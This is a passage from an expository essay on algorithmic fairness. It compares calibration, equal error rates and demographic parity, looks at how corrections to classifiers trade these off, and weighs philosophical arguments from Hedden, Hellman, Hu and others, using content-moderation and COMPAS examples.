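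Demographic parity and error-rate balance can also be compatible when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose a platform sorts posts into harmless, rude and violent. Violent posts make up the same share of each group's posts, but the two groups differ in how many of the rest are rude. A classifier that flags 80% of violent posts in each group and nothing else satisfies error-rate balance, because it flags each kind of post at the same rate in both groups. It also satisfies demographic parity, because it flags the same share of each group's posts overall, and it is still informative about which posts are violent.

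### The pairs compared

The table assumes yes-or-no outcomes and leaves out trivial classifiers that flag nobody.

| Combination | Possible when | Cost if base rates differ |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration and equal average scores for positives and for negatives | Base rates are equal or prediction is perfect | No imperfect score achieves it |
| Equal precision and equal error rates | Base rates are equal or there are no false positives | Only near-certain cases can be flagged, so many positives may be missed |
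| Calibration and the same distribution of scores | Base rates are equal | No score achieves it, even a perfect one |
| Calibration and equal flag rates at one threshold | Each group's flagged cases are positive at least as often as the threshold, and its unflagged cases less often | Less informative scores and unequal error rates |
| Equal flag rates and equal error rates | Base rates are equal or decisions are unrelated to the outcome | Decisions are no better than a lottery |
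| Calibration and one equal generalised error rate (Pleiss and colleagues) | The larger error is no greater than the other group's error when everyone in it gets the base rate | Random loss of information in one group and a wider gap in the other error |
| Calibrated scores and decisions with equal error rates (Reich and Vijaykumar) | Some pair of error rates is achievable in both groups and meets the same two conditions on flagged and unflagged cases | Unequal precision, less accurate scores and some randomised decisions |

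## How large the conflict is and what corrections do to it

When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a classifier must violate the criteria to some degree. The practical importance of the violation depends on its size, and few people would object to a gap of half a percentage point. Elzayn and Goldin derived an equation that determines the net size of the violation and relates it to the model's accuracy.

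### The accounting identity

The equation applies to any score that is calibrated overall, meaning that when both groups are pooled, a share s of the cases with score s is positive. This condition is weaker than calibration within groups, because the score can still overstate one group's risk and understate the other's.

Elzayn and Goldin measure two kinds of unfairness. Error imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among cases with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' shares of positives among cases with the same score. With suitable weights,

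**error imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (A's share of the positives − A's share of the negatives)**

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a positive outcome counts as 1 and a negative one as 0. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

For the reported posts, a calibrated score s has an average squared error of s(1 − s), which is 0.16 for posts scored 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.0475 for posts scored 0.05. The average over all 2,000 posts is 0.115. Group A wrote 500 of the 700 rule-breaking posts (71.4%) and 500 of the 1,300 harmless ones (38.5%), a difference of 0.330. The total is therefore 0.115 × 0.330 = 0.0379.

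The scores are calibrated within both groups, so miscalibration is zero and the whole total falls on error imbalance. Each gap has a weight equal to the share of all cases it concerns, multiplied by each group's share of those cases:

- Among rule-breaking posts, the weight is 0.35 × 5/7 × 2/7 = 0.071. The gap in average scores is 0.03, so the term is 0.0021.
- Among harmless posts, the weight is 0.65 × 5/13 × 8/13 = 0.154. The gap is 0.2325, so the term is 0.0358.

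The weights are largest where both groups are well represented. If one group wrote only 1% of the harmless posts, a gap on those posts would count about a twenty-fifth as much as if each group had written half. A small minority can therefore suffer a severe gap that hardly affects the total.

The proof splits up a covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. The covariance between belonging to group A and breaking the rules is 0.075. Of this, 0.0371 is legitimate, in the sense that rule-breaking posts get higher scores and group A has more of them. The remaining 0.0379 has to appear as error imbalance or miscalibration. The legitimate part grows as the model gets better at separating rule-breaking posts from harmless ones, and with a perfect model it would be the full 0.075.

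#### Wrongs that cancel out

The terms can be positive or negative, so unfairness in one direction can offset unfairness in the other. In the earlier example of two equally large groups with base rates of 50%, the model gives one group's posts scores of 0.8 or 0.2 and the other's 0.6 or 0.4. The first group's rule-breaking posts score 0.16 higher on average than the second's, and its harmless posts score 0.16 lower. The two terms are +0.02 and −0.02, so the total is zero, even though people in the second group who wrote harmless posts have an obvious complaint. Elzayn and Goldin don't claim that such offsets are ethically acceptable, and suggest that a regulator could limit the largest gap instead.

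### What accuracy changes

If the groups and outcomes stay the same, only a change in mean squared error can change the total. Scoring every reported post at its group's base rate would raise the total from 0.0379 to 0.0676, while perfect prediction would reduce it to zero. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements.

That is true of the net total but not of every gap within it. Suppose the model in the last example had started with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 for both groups and then improved only for the first. It would be more accurate and the total would still be zero, but a gap would have opened between the scores of the two groups' harmless posts.

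A correction that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can only move unfairness from one kind to another, and one that increases the error also increases the total unfairness. The identity can show this for yes-or-no decisions if the flag is treated as a score with two values, the share of positives among all flagged posts and the share among all unflagged posts. The figures below are for the reported posts.

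| | Mean squared error | Total | Error imbalance | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.1150 | 0.0379 | 0.0379 | 0 |
| Flags at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.1185 | 0.0391 | 0.0160 | 0.0231 |
| Flags after equalising both error rates | 0.1505 | 0.0496 | 0 | 0.0496 |

Replacing the scores with flags moves more than half of the total into miscalibration, because the flags discard the difference between the two groups' low scores. Equalising the error rates by removing some of group B's posts at random moves the rest into miscalibration too, and raises the total by about a quarter.

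Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on four standard data sets: COMPAS, US census incomes, German credit applications and a Portuguese bank's marketing calls. They trained four types of model with increasing numbers of features, and the measured total closely followed the prediction as error fell. They then tried nine correction methods from the widely used software libraries Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which raised the total.

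In a further test, they added a penalty for error imbalance to a regression. As they increased the penalty, imbalance fell, but miscalibration grew and the total rose. Penalising imbalance only among positive cases had less predictable effects. Imbalance among negative cases also fell in some data sets, but in COMPAS it shifted so far that it changed direction.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove a similar limit for demographic parity. For yes-or-no decisions, they give a lower bound on the sum of the gap in flag rates and the larger of the two gaps in error rates. The bound is the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the share of positives flagged and the share of negatives flagged. The reported posts, with both error rates at 20% and an 18-point gap in removals, are exactly at this bound. The platform could halve the removal gap and keep its error rates equal across groups by leaving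 up a random half of all posts without consulting the model. It would then catch 40% of rule-breaking posts instead of 80%.

### Small tolerances

Few organisations need exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examines when precision, the false positive rate and the false negative rate can all be nearly equal across groups. Suppose 50% of one group's posts and 40% of another's break the rules, and the platform catches 80% of the rule-breaking posts in each group. If precision is 80% in the first group and 78% in the second, the false positive rates are 20% and 15%. Each of the three measures then differs between the groups by no more than five percentage points.

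A larger base-rate gap makes this much harder. Groups A and B have base rates of 50% and 20%. With 80% precision and equal false negative rates for both groups, the platform could keep their false positive rates within five points of each other only if it caught no more than about 27% of rule-breaking posts. To catch 80% of them and stay within five points, it would need precision of at least 92% for both groups.

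Bell and colleagues measured the effect of a tolerance by dividing each rate into steps of one percentage point and counting the possible combinations across all pairs of base rates. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many combinations where the base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both base rates were near 50%.

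They then looked at 32 pairings of an outcome with a protected or sensitive attribute, from five real data sets. For each, they searched for a set of people to flag that nearly equalised all three measures, with precision capped at 70%. A set of some size worked in all but three pairings. One exception was a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27.0% for rural students and 8.6% for urban ones. Long commutes in the United States had a slightly wider gap, from 48.5% to 69.2% across four racial groups, but there were solutions that flagged anywhere from 5% to 55% of people. Dividing people by race and sex together generally widens the gaps and leaves fewer solutions.

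These results are encouraging, but the search used the true outcomes to choose whom to flag, which no deployed classifier can do. It showed that suitable sets of people exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open whether a model could find them. Penn and Patty mention one attempt to answer this question, a method by Hsu and colleagues that adjusts a trained model's outputs to satisfy several criteria approximately.

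The tolerance also becomes easier to meet when a system flags few people. If the platform removed only 80 of the 2,000 reported posts and 24 were harmless, the gap in false positive rates would be under five points even if all 24 came from group A. Bell and colleagues found that tight limits on the number of flags made fair solutions more common, and they attribute this to higher precision. Some of the effect may come from measuring the gap in percentage points, because two small rates can differ by only a few points.

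### How corrections work

Developers can correct a model by changing its training data, its training objective or the thresholds applied to its scores.

#### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting, which Amsterdam used for a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, makes some training cases count more than others. The usual weight is the share of cases in the group times the share with the outcome, divided by the share with both. For the reported posts, this gives:

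| | Breaks the rules | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Group B | 1.75 | 0.81 |

In the weighted data, 35% of each group's posts break the rules, so group membership no longer predicts the outcome. But a model that can still tell the two groups' posts apart would learn different scores for them. Posts that originally scored 0.8 would score 0.68 in group A and 0.90 in group B, although 80% of them break the rules in both groups. The low scores would become 0.12 in group A and 0.10 in group B. At a threshold of 0.5, the platform would remove the same posts as before, but the scores would no longer be calibrated.

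The weakness also appears in real models, though they respond less neatly. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) compared several corrections and found that reweighting traded off fairness and accuracy efficiently but often left substantial disparities in flag rates.

#### Constraints during training

Agarwal and colleagues instead trained classifiers to minimise errors subject to limits on the gaps between groups. Their algorithm alternates between training a classifier on weighted examples and raising the penalty for the limit that the classifier breaks most. If the classifier flags too many of group A's harmless posts, for example, each such mistake carries a larger penalty in the next round. The final system chooses at random among the classifiers from all the rounds. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*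 (2026) describes the two steps as a learner and an auditor responding to each other.

Agarwal and colleagues' method can enforce demographic parity or error-rate balance but not calibration or equal precision. Its limits must apply to groups of cases that are fixed in advance, such as group A's harmless posts, but precision depends on which cases the classifier flags. On three of four data sets, the method removed most of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The exception was Dutch census data, where errors increased by the largest proportion.

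#### Separate thresholds

The third approach leaves the model unchanged. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, plot the share of positives caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, with one curve for each group. One threshold per group is generally enough to equalise the share of positives caught, but equalising both error rates requires a point that both groups can reach. If the curves don't cross at a useful point, the system has to choose at random between two thresholds for some cases in at least one group.

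When error rates must be equal, the group that is hardest to predict therefore limits how well the model can do for every group. Matsui Smola and Smola tested this on three data sets, each split ten ways. In all 30 tests, equalizing error rates left the harder-to-predict group with the most informative decisions that any threshold could provide, but made decisions less informative for the group that the model predicted better.

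*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) trained 11,000 models and found that setting a separate threshold for each group matched or beat every other method at every tolerance for unequal error rates. Researchers had long assumed that more elaborate methods would do better because separate thresholds are so simple. To compare the methods' underlying scores, Cruz and Hardt first undid each fairness correction by choosing the thresholds that gave the best accuracy. They then took the most accurate model and set its group thresholds at different tolerances.

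Agarwal and colleagues found that thresholds sometimes reduced accuracy more than constrained training did. Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons often used different underlying models, or compared exact equality with approximate equality. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) also found that rules applied to an ordinary score outperformed a constrained-training method, though it tested this on census income data and for demographic parity. Cruz and Hardt tested only tables of survey data, so it isn't clear that their result extends to classifiers that read posts or chatbot requests.

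### A test across eight domains

A method that can reach the best trade-off may still fail with an ordinary software package and limited data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied Fairlearn's group thresholds in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law school, two kinds of lending, healthcare, education and a benchmark collection. Two evaluations used the same law school data. Each evaluation included two or three models, for a total of 21 cases. Narla set thresholds for demographic parity and, separately, for error-rate balance.

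The demographic parity correction helped most where the original gap was large. It narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where flag rates had differed by more than 20 points. For one law school model, the gap fell from 35 points to 3. Where the original gap was under 5 points, the correction widened it in three of four cases, but only slightly. The largest increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points, in a data set that compared types of business rather than groups of people. The error-rate correction widened that model's gap more, from 7 points to 18.

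The five failures among the high-disparity cases seem to come mainly from measurement and set-up:

- Four involved tiny groups. The COMPAS test data, for instance, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the reported gap compared the highest and lowest rates of any group. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the correction narrowed the gap in all four.
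- The fifth was a model predicting student performance that had almost memorised its training data. Thresholds chosen on the same data widened the gap from 24 points to 36, but thresholds chosen on data the model had not seen reduced it to less than one.

Some apparent successes are also misleading. One lending model originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income quartile as for the highest. After the correction, the ratio was 0.97, but low-income borrowers were not flagged less often. The model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quartile, up from less than 4% overall, although the true default rate was 20%. The fairness constraint may not be responsible for the whole increase, because the software had also switched to an objective that gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal importance.

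### Do separate thresholds discriminate?

One objection to group thresholds is that they treat people differently because of their group. In the example of the reported posts, the platform equalises error rates by removing some of group B's posts with a score of 0.05 and leaving up all of group A's posts with a score of 0.2, which are four times as likely to break the rules.

The objection to using different thresholds for different groups is weaker when the same score corresponds to different levels of risk in each group. Women with a high-risk COMPAS rating reoffended less often than men with the same rating, so a higher threshold for women could hold both sexes to the same standard of risk. The platform can't justify different thresholds this way, because its scores are already calibrated.

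Hardt and colleagues give a different reason for requiring equal error rates. Under a single threshold, the burden of the model's uncertainty falls on innocent people in the group with more false positives. Requiring equal error rates makes the decision-maker share that burden, since its decisions are less accurate until it can predict well for every group, and this gives it a reason to collect better data. That may be a good incentive, but in the example its first effect is to remove 120 more harmless posts from group B without restoring any from group A.

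Allowing a small gap in error rates between groups can make decisions less arbitrary. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, a tolerance of five percentage points made random decisions unnecessary. Constrained training uses group membership to choose the classifier but does not require a person's group when the decision is made. The classifier may then rely on features that reveal the group, so it may still treat groups differently in a way that is harder to see.

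Hardt and colleagues also construct two cases in which scores, outcomes and group membership have the same joint distribution, yet the objection is right in only one of them. In the first, a lender's score combines an applicant's financial record with their group, or with something that reveals it, such as the language they speak at home. Separate thresholds cancel out the part of the score that comes from group membership. In the second, the score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between groups and fully determines the chance of repayment. Separate thresholds then hold equally wealthy applicants from different groups to different standards. Because the joint distribution is the same, a lender cannot tell the cases apart using only scores, outcomes and group membership.

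## Whether fairness requires calibration or equal error rates

Statistics alone cannot distinguish Hardt and colleagues' two lenders, so choosing between the criteria needs a moral argument. Most such arguments start from the principle of treating like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that this principle supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute. If people are alike when they have the same score, fairness seems to require that a given score correspond to the same risk in every group. If they are alike when they behave the same way, fairness seems to require that innocent people in every group be equally likely to be flagged.

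### The argument for calibration

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the case for calibration in three steps:

1. If scores are miscalibrated between groups, the same score is evidence of a different risk in each group.
2. Anyone who interprets the score correctly must then reach a different conclusion depending on the person's group.
3. Giving people such scores therefore seems to amount to treating them differently because of their group.

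Hedden notes that fairness may require only the weaker condition of sufficiency, which does not require the risk to equal the score. A model that overstated everyone's risk by the same amount would be inaccurate, but not unfair to either group.

Calibration can also require a model to use group membership. Suppose everyone in one room has a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads and everyone in another has a coin with a 30% chance, but the coins are unlabelled. A model can give calibrated scores only by using which room a person is in. Hedden would sooner give up the rule against using group membership than calibration.

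The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, objects that calibration and equal precision concern what to believe, while fairness usually concerns what to do. She gives the example of a doctor who thought it very unlikely that a baby had caught rabies from a bat in the house, but recommended treatment because untreated rabies is fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because the consequences of a mistake differ.

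Hellman also doubts that unequal accuracy is enough to make a test unfair. Her example is an exam that measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's. Whether men have a complaint depends on whether their grades are too low, too high or wrong equally often in both directions. At any particular score, though, miscalibration overstates one group's risk relative to the other's. Members of that group who receive that score have a complaint even if others in the group benefit at other scores.

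In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we don't think a lack of calibration makes a human hiring process unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

#### Which group gives the score its meaning?

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Lily Hu (2024) disputes the first step of the argument. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. Her example has eight equally large groups of people, all with a risk score of 8. The table gives the share of each group that turns out positive.

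| | Men aged 35 | Women aged 35 | Men aged 20 | Women aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| White | 100% | 60% | 90% | 70% |

The average risk is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a risk of 80% if we go by her race or age, 67.5% if we go by her sex, and 70% if we go by all three. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. COMPAS shows a similar pattern. Black and white defendants it labels high-risk reoffend at about the same rate, but women with that label reoffend at a lower rate than men.

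Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because for any other predictor we could define a group that contains only its mistakes. Calibrating within more groups helps, but Hu argues that it cannot guarantee that a score means the same thing for any two people. If we knew which group gave the right probability for each person, we could look that probability up and would not need the assurance calibration is meant to provide.

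A defender of calibration could make the weaker claim that scores mean the same on average for each race, but Hu thinks this is little comfort to the individuals concerned. Her argument defeats the claim that a racially calibrated score treats each person according to their own risk. But it doesn't show that a known racial gap in outcomes at the same score would be harmless, and she leaves open that calibration could matter for other reasons. It doesn't favour error-rate balance either, since a false positive rate for Black defendants is also an average over people of different ages and sexes.

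### The argument for equal error rates

The usual argument for equal error rates rests on what Elzayn and Goldin call horizontal equity:

1. If a decision is meant to depend on some behaviour, people who are alike in that behaviour should receive the same treatment, whatever their group.
2. People who have not broken the rule are alike in this respect.
3. If false positive rates differ, innocent people in one group are more likely to receive a flag.
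4. The difference is therefore unfair.

The weak point is that the decision-maker doesn't know who is innocent. Two innocent people may present different evidence, and it isn't obvious that acting on the evidence wrongs either of them. David Gray Grant, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, gives the example of a poor person who would repay a loan. Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts default, and poor applicants often lack the features that would set them apart from their neighbours. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness".

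Hellman starts instead from the harm that each kind of error does. Airport security accepts many false alarms because missing a terrorist could be deadly. Criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and the jurist William Blackstone put the ratio at ten guilty people freed for every innocent person convicted. Hellman argues that such a policy can be stated either as a required level of confidence or as a ratio between the two kinds of error. If courts convicted Black defendants on the balance of probabilities and white defendants only beyond reasonable doubt, everyone would recognise this as discrimination. She argues that applying Blackstone's ratio only to white defendants would also be discrimination.

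She therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which is a weaker test than requiring both rates to match. On ProPublica's figures, the ratio for COMPAS is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. The tool seems to weigh missed reoffenders more heavily than false alarms for Black defendants, and the reverse for white defendants. Babic and Johnson King similarly treat unequal ratios as initial evidence that a decision-maker does not care equally about both groups.

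But Hellman acknowledges that this appearance can mislead. The ratio depends on who goes through the system as well as on the rule applied to them. If police arrested the first 100 people they met in the street, a court should acquit far more than ten for every conviction, because it would have no evidence against most of them.

### Infra-marginality

This problem is called infra-marginality. Hedden traces it to Ayres's 2002 work on police practices, and credits Corbett-Davies and Goel with bringing it into the debate about algorithms in 2018. A marginal case is one close to the threshold. On Corbett-Davies and Goel's view, a fair system treats marginal cases the same in every group, so the least suspicious Black person it flags should be exactly as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags. Error rates also depend on how many people are far from the threshold, which may differ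 between groups for other reasons.

Among the reported posts, group A has 500 harmless ones, and the platform removes 100 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. Suppose someone now reports another 1,500 of the group's posts, all obviously harmless, and the model correctly scores them at 0. The false positive rate drops to 5% (100 out of 2,000), the same as in group B, and the groups' base rates, precision and false negative rates are now equal too. But the platform still removes the same posts as before, and the people who wrote the 100 harmless ones are no better off.

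A threshold already expresses a judgement about costs. If a wrongful flag is k times as bad as a missed case, flagging someone with a probability s of being positive does less expected harm than not flagging them when

k(1 − s) < s, or s > k/(k + 1).

Blackstone's ten to one gives a threshold of about 91%, and weighing the two errors equally gives 50%. The platform uses a 50% threshold on calibrated scores, so it weighs the errors equally in both groups. But in the original example, the ratio of the two error rates was 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. So a classifier can weigh the errors in the same way for everyone, as Hellman thinks fairness requires, and still have different error ratios in different groups.

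Equal error rates can also hide a double standard, as they did when the platform removed some of group B's posts and left up riskier ones from group A. In the abstract for a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel warned that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is supposed to protect, and that calibration does little to guarantee equitable decisions.

### People, coins and rooms

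Hedden's main argument against error-rate balance is a thought experiment that leaves out everything controversial about predicting human behaviour. Each person receives a coin at random. The coins are biased to different degrees, and each is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person is also randomly assigned to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads.

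The predictor uses the number on the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

- Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75, of whom 9 get heads, and 8 people with coins labelled 0.125, of whom 1 does.
- Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6, of whom 6 get heads, and 10 people with coins labelled 0.4, of whom 4 do.

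Each room has 20 people and 10 heads, so the base rates are equal. Hedden checks ten criteria other than calibration, and the predictor violates all of them.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
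| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Hedden argues that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness, because this predictor violates all of them and is still perfectly fair. He adds that violating them is not even partly unfair, since nothing about the predictor is unfair. The violations occur because Room A's coins are easier to predict. The impossibility theorems don't explain them, because the base rates are equal.

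Hedden's coin example satisfies calibration because each score is a coin's true chance of landing heads, whichever room the coin is in. That doesn't prove that fairness requires calibration, and Hedden says only that it is "perhaps" necessary. He also doubts that it is sufficient, because fairness may also depend on a model's inner workings. For example, a lender can discriminate while its scores remain calibrated.

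Hedden argues that the result also holds in cases without coins. If borrowers were divided between two rooms at random, a calibrated model that predicts loan defaults might violate the same ten criteria, but it would not be unfair to anyone because of their room, even if the borrowers' circumstances resulted from injustice.

Random assignment limits what the example shows about large groups. With thousands of people, both rooms would almost certainly have nearly the same mix of coins, and the gaps would nearly disappear. A large gap between two real populations therefore needs an explanation other than chance.

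### Replies to the coin case

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, agree that there is no injustice in the coin case, but they think this is because the groups have no history, nothing depends on the predictions, and an innocent statistical artefact explains the difference in performance. They say the game would start to seem more unfair if it were repeated with rewards and penalties, and that background injustice would make it worse.

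Hedden anticipates the point about stakes. If everyone predicted to get heads had to pay a fine, people whose coins landed tails would pay it 40% of the time in room B and 30% in room A, but they would pay because of their coins, not their room. He also thinks that if a criterion matters only once someone acts on a prediction, it is more natural to call the decision unfair than the prediction.

Lazar and Stone think fairness applies to predictive models as well as to decisions. Their principle is that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. They argue that developers in an unjust society tend to treat the advantaged group as normal and build for it. Exam-monitoring software, for instance, works worse for people with darker skin partly because of how cameras are designed. A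 developer who could fix this and doesn't would violate the principle, regardless of how anyone used the output.

The principle doesn't require equal error rates. Lazar and Stone regard a gap in error rates as less objectionable if it comes from infra-marginality, and worse if it comes from training on data that reflect past injustice. They also reply to Hedden that a norm can apply in particular circumstances without applying in every possible world, so a fair predictor that violates the norm in an imaginary world doesn't show that the norm fails to apply in ours. This seems right, but it is compatible with Hedden's conclusion, which is only that the criteria are not necessary for fairness. He accepts that violating them may be evidence of unfairness.

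*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises another reply, which Hertweck wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints, so a result about coins does not necessarily apply to people.

#### Other criteria that survive

The coin predictor satisfies base rate tracking as well as calibration. Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking, which is a weaker condition on groups' average scores. The average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room.

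Eva argues that base rate tracking matters and calibration doesn't. In his example, which Hu discusses, an algorithm scores drivers from four equally large groups by credit rating alone.

| | Actual risk of an accident | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Young and old drivers have the same average risk and the same average score. But among drivers with a score of 5%, the old are safer than the young, and among those with a score of 10%, the old are more dangerous. Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to both age groups, because it doesn't systematically favour either.

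Hu is not persuaded. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a more dangerous young driver, and does not benefit from the lenient scoring of old drivers with bad credit. The algorithm also separates young drivers by a credit rating that is irrelevant to their risk. Base rate tracking can detect bias against a group as a whole, but it lets wrongs to individuals within the group cancel out.

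Fabian Beigang proposes comparing only people who are similar in every respect except their group. People with identical coins get identical predictions in either room, so the coin predictor always passes this test. With real groups, it is harder to decide what counts as similar. Suppose a bank rejects a Black applicant and accepts a white one with a higher income. If income is separate from race, the two applicants are not a matched pair. But some philosophers think that disadvantages such as low income are part of what race is in an unequal society. On this view, matching on income would remove some of what the comparison is supposed to measure.

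### When base rates are unjust

Infra-marginality explains how applying the same standard to every group can produce unequal error rates, but not why the groups have different distributions of risk. Hellman gives two reasons to investigate a difference in error ratios.

The data used to compare groups may be wrong. In *Craig v. Boren*, a US Supreme Court case from the 1970s, Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state cited higher arrest rates for drunk driving among young men. Justice Brennan was sceptical, since police might arrest reckless young men but escort young women home. The same doubt applies to race when arrest records are used to measure reoffending.

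Hellman's other reason applies even to accurate data. Suppose prisoners who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts the abuse against them makes no factual mistake, but it uses one injustice as grounds for imposing a further burden, which she calls compounding injustice. In her view, unequal error ratios therefore suggest unfairness but are not themselves unfair. She thinks they give institutions a reason to spend money on better data and to be cautious about using the data they have.

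*Proceed with Caution* argues that we cannot judge which cases are alike without considering the social structures behind them. Two people with the same criminal record may not be alike if police patrol only one of their neighbourhoods heavily.

Comparing error rates may not be enough to identify the wrong in using evidence that depends on structural injustice. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) discusses two algorithms whose mistakes, including unnecessary stops and fatal shootings, both fall disproportionately on minorities. The algorithms seem equally unfair by that measure, but the evidence behind one's predictions may depend more on structural injustice than the evidence behind the other's.

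Hedden argues that the injustice often lies outside the algorithm, and that we should correct it there if we can. He compares this to congestion charges, which reduce traffic but burden poor drivers more heavily. The best response may be to keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. Similarly, a government could keep an accurate prediction and change the penalties, or address the conditions that produce the risk. But he concedes that such reforms are often politically impossible and rarely within the control of the people who build algorithms. In some of these cases, he says, there is good reason to change or abandon an algorithm that is itself fair.

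### The case for demographic parity

Hedden reports that demographic parity is widely rejected because even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ. This objection depends on the labels being accurate.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 reported posts, of which 200 really break the rules. Moderators have misread one group's slang and marked another 100 of its posts as abuse. A model that perfectly predicts the moderators' verdicts removes 300 of this group's posts and 200 of the other's. Judged by those verdicts, the model is calibrated and makes no errors. In reality, it removes one in eight of the harmless posts from the group whose slang the moderators misread, and none from the other group. If the verdicts are treated as correct, demographic parity is the only one of the three main criteria that reveals any difference between the groups.

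However, the platform can infer unfairness from the removal rates only if it has some reason to think that the two groups break the rules about equally often. Otherwise it cannot distinguish this case from one where all 300 posts are abusive. Equalising the rates would not solve the problem. Removing another 100 of the other group's posts would add 100 wrongful removals. Restoring a random 100 of the 300 posts would bring back only about 33 harmless ones and about 67 that break the rules. When labels are unreliable, unequal flag rates are a good reason to check them, but equalising the rates is a poor substitute for correcting the labels.

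The other case for demographic parity applies when the labels are accurate but injustice caused the gap in base rates. Education shows why people disagree about this. Ferrara treats it as a legitimate feature for ranking people, and warns that demographic parity would count a gender gap as unfair even if differences in education explained it. Hellman imagines that Black people have more often left school early because their schools were worse. Using education to predict reoffending would then make past mistreatment a reason to treat them worse now.

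If we accept Hellman's view, showing that education explains a gap doesn't excuse it. But that doesn't automatically mean we should require demographic parity, because it matters what the institution is distributing. Equal admission rates could give people from worse schools opportunities they had unjustly lost, but a benefits office that equalised investigation rates by investigating more honest claimants from the better-off group would not compensate anyone.

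### How the stakes change the answer

The same error rates can be objectionable in one use and acceptable in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of using COMPAS to decide who receives helpful services instead of who stays in prison. A higher false positive rate for Black prisoners would then mean that more of them received help they didn't strictly need, which hardly seems unfair to them. Missing people who needed help would be the more serious mistake, so the false negative rate would matter more.

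When being flagged does little harm, it may even be fairer to ignore differences in risk. Airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers are far less likely than others to be carrying anything forbidden, and many people would object if staff screened only the passengers they considered risky. This also counts against Eva's view that scores should always reflect differences in base rates.

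A mistake can also harm one group more than another. Robert Long argues that we should then set different thresholds. Suppose a fraud investigation suspends a claimant's payments, and wrongly investigating someone in a group with no savings is twice as bad as missing a fraudulent claim. In another group, the two mistakes are equally bad. By the formula above, the threshold should be about 67% in the group without savings and 50% in the other. This would give equal weight to equal harm, but the groups' error rates might still differ.

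Hellman concluded in 2020 that US constitutional law forbids different cut-offs by race. She thought it might still allow a model to weight other facts differently by race. Unstable housing, for example, may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. A model that took this into account could make fewer mistakes while holding everyone to the same standard of risk.

The comparisons so far count only the people whom the algorithm scores. Aziz Huq argues that we should also count other members of the same minority, including potential victims of crime, since much violent crime occurs within racial groups. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that wrongly gives many well-prepared men low grades. Less prepared men who never took the exam might benefit from weaker competition for jobs, but this would not make the exam fair to the men who took it. She is right that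 a benefit to one person does not cancel a wrong to another, but an institution setting a threshold still has to consider both. If most of the abuse in group A's posts is aimed at other members of group A, a higher threshold would protect the group's harmless posts but leave more of its members exposed to abuse.

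## What makes a feature a proxy

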